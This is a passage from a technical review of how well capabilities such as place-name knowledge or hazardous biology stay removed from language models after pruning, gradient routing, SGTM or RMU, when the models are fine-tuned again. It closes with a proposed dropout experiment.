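The DistilGPT2 results are even harder to interpret. Deleting random neurons did far more damage than deleting the supposed place-name neurons, which suggests that the ranking had missed many of the neurons this model relied on. Lo and colleagues interpret the slower recovery after random deletion as a sign that quick recovery is specific to concept neurons, but the randomly pruned model had much more performance to recover. The model that lost the supposed place-name neurons ended well above its original score, so part of its improvement probably came from further training.

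The study is more informative about where a concept can reappear. After retraining, the share of the neurons most associated with place names fell from 22% to 9% in DistilBERT's last layer and rose from 14% to 20% in an earlier one. Some of this shift may come from the measure itself. It ranks neurons, so deleting the top ones, many of them in late layers, moves others up the ranking even if they have learned nothing new.

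Individual neurons give clearer evidence. One DistilBERT neuron at first responded most to words such as "Bronze", "Thoroughbred" and "Egyptian". After two passes of retraining it responded strongly to "Damascus", and after eight its top words included "Maltese" and "Malaysian" alongside "Bronze" and "Egyptian". It had picked up the deleted concept, place names, and kept part of its old one. Lo and colleagues found that the neurons that took over place names had tended to respond to related words before, though they caution that the relationship is loose. A developer who wanted to delete the concept again would therefore have to find a new set of neurons, and deleting them would damage whatever else they did.

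Cloud and colleagues suggest that pruned models relearn quickly because it is hard to identify exactly the right neurons after training. Fine-tuning can build on any neurons that the search misses.

There seem to be few newer tests of this kind. Orgad and colleagues pruned the small set of weights that mattered most for harmful answers in three language models, then fine-tuned the models on harmful material, and the behaviour partly returned. When they read the answers, they found that standard automatic classifiers overstated the danger, because many answers had the form and topic of a harmful response but no usable content. A separate judge model also rated the pruned models' answers as less useful to a malicious user than those of models fine-tuned without pruning. Pruning therefore had some lasting effect, but partial recovery is unsurprising because the knowledge behind the behaviour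 was still in place.

### Retraining a model after ERA

Gradient routing should do better than searching for a capability after training, because the developer decides in advance where the capability goes. Cloud and colleagues tested this on their children's story model by deleting the added neurons and then retraining the model on 64 stories about trees and forests. They recorded the lowest forget loss the model reached on new stories during retraining.

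When every forest story was labelled, the model trained on filtered data resisted retraining best, and retraining undid most of RMU's effect. After retraining, the ERA model had a higher forget loss than the RMU model, but ERA training had already made the model worse at forest stories before the deletion. When Cloud and colleagues subtracted each model's loss before unlearning from its loss after retraining, the difference was about the same for ERA and RMU. Applying RMU on top of ERA worked better than either alone, which suggests that each method removes something the other leaves behind.

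The order changed when some of the forest stories had no label. ERA then resisted retraining better than every alternative, including filtering.

The test used only 64 forest stories, less than a thousandth of the about 80,000 in the full training set. It measures how much a model recovers after brief exposure, but not how much text a determined user would need for a full recovery.

### Retraining the virology model

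In the virology experiment, Cloud and colleagues did even less retraining. After the repair on web text, they trained the model for 20 steps on two hazardous-biology texts and again took the lowest loss.

| Text | Loss before deletion | Lowest loss after retraining | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| hazardous biology | 2.596 | 2.778 | 0.182 |
| hazardous biology, without the 20 routed tokens | 2.567 | 2.738 | 0.171 |
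| ordinary web text | 2.925 | 2.957 | 0.032 |

A loss increase of 0.182 raises perplexity by about 20%, compared with 3% on web text. The loss stayed high even without the routed tokens, so the deletion had an effect on hazardous biology that fine-tuning on two texts did not reverse.

The size of that effect remains unclear. Cloud and colleagues didn't retrain a model that had never seen the hazardous texts, so there is no baseline for the rise of 0.182. Two texts also contain too little virology to reteach the subject to a model that had really lost it. The result rules out an almost instant recovery but provides little evidence about longer fine-tuning.

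### Retraining a model after SGTM

In the fullest test, Shilov and colleagues fine-tuned all the weights of their Wikipedia models on an even mixture of biology and other articles until the loss on biology matched the ordinary model's. Each step contained about 260,000 tokens of biology.

| How biology was removed | Steps to reach the ordinary model's loss | Biology tokens | Compared with the strict filter |
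|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 50 | 13 million | 14% |
| weak filter (no biology articles) | 325 | 85 million | 92% |
| SGTM | 350 | 92 million | 100% |
| strict filter (related subjects also left out) | 350 | 92 million | 100% |

The Wikipedia text contained roughly 137 million tokens of biology. Undoing SGTM therefore took about two-thirds of that amount of biology text, and undoing RMU took less than a tenth. For the first 150 steps, the SGTM model even had a higher loss on biology than the strictly filtered model.

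The deleted heads and neurons could not contribute to the recovery. SGTM sets the weights into and out of them to zero, which makes the gradients of those weights zero too, so ordinary fine-tuning never changes them. The model had to relearn biology in the remaining weights. It needed as much text to do this as a model that had never trained on biology articles, so those weights probably held little more biology than that model's did.

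#### Whether general damage explains the result

SGTM models predict general text slightly worse than filtered ones, so slow relearning might only mean that the model is worse at everything. To check this, Shilov and colleagues took an earlier checkpoint of each of the two filtered models, from the point where its loss on general knowledge matched the finished SGTM model's. This was after 8,500 steps for the weak filter and 8,000 for the strict one, out of about 9,700. They then fine-tuned these checkpoints in the same way.

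The SGTM model now reached the target in about the same number of steps as the weakly filtered one, and its loss stayed above the strictly filtered one's for only about the first 100 steps. General damage may well explain its small lead over the weak filter in the table. It almost certainly doesn't explain the sevenfold difference from RMU, because the fully trained filtered models had the best general performance and still took 325 and 350 steps to reach the target.

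The check also showed a weakness in SGTM, because the model's loss on biology fell faster at first than the weakly filtered model's. The two losses then followed the same path. Shilov and colleagues think SGTM removes some biology knowledge only superficially, so it returns easily, and removes the rest more deeply.

This is the best available evidence that restoring a removed capability can be about as hard as teaching it to a model that never learned it. But the evidence covers only one subject in one small model, and loss is the only measure.

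### What would dropout training do?

No published study appears to have trained a network with LayerDrop or targeted dropout, pruned a chosen capability from it, and measured how fast that capability returned. Fan and colleagues found that fine-tuning barely improved a LayerDrop model after they removed half its layers, but they tested it on ordinary text, where the pruning had done little damage. Experiments on how dropout arranges functions inside a network support two different predictions.

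One possibility is that dropout speeds up recovery. If dropout leads a model to store several copies of a fact, as Liu and colleagues suspect, pruning may miss some of them. A surviving copy could be too weak to produce the right answer but still help fine-tuning restore the fact faster, like the detector in the calculation above. With LayerDrop, the surviving copies should mostly be in other layers.

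The other prediction applies to targeted dropout, which moves useful work out of the lowest-ranked weights, so deleting those weights would leave almost nothing to relearn. If a developer instead found and deleted the high-ranked weights that a capability depends on, few backups should remain elsewhere, and recovery should be slow. But those weights probably serve many other purposes, so deleting them could do a lot of general damage.

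A controlled experiment could decide between these predictions:

1. Train several models from the same starting weights on the same text, with no dropout, ordinary dropout, LayerDrop or targeted dropout. A harmless forget set such as Wikipedia's biology articles would do.
2. Train a twin of each model with the same kind of dropout but without the forget set.
3. Prune the capability from the first group with one method, such as Pochinkov and Schoots' ranking of neurons, until the forget loss has risen by the same amount in every model. Repair each briefly on the same retain data.
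4. Fine-tune the pruned models and the twins on one part of the forget set, with dropout switched off, and test them on another part.
5. Count the tokens each one needs to reach the forget loss of the complete model trained with the same kind of dropout, and divide the pruned model's count by its twin's.

The twins are necessary because dropout may change how quickly a network learns any subject, even a new one. A ratio near 1 would mean that the pruned model relearns the subject as slowly as a model never trained on it. With the strictly filtered model as the twin, the corresponding ratio in Shilov and colleagues' experiment is 0.14 for RMU and 1 for SGTM. Including an SGTM model would therefore help confirm that the test can detect a thorough removal.

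If LayerDrop gives a lower ratio than training without dropout, scattered copies speed up recovery. If targeted dropout gives a higher ratio than training without dropout, concentrating a network's function makes deletion more lasting. To test whether LayerDrop's backups are in other layers, one version of the experiment could prune from a single layer and another from all layers. If the backups are in other layers, recovery should be faster when pruning is confined to a single layer.

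Step 3 is the most likely to go wrong. A model with many copies may need much heavier pruning to raise its forget loss by the required amount, and its general performance may collapse first. Researchers would then have to compare it with a twin from an earlier stage of training that has the same retain loss, as Shilov and colleagues did. If no amount of pruning raises the forget loss without destroying the model, the capability is too widely spread for this kind of deletion, and how fast it would return no longer matters.
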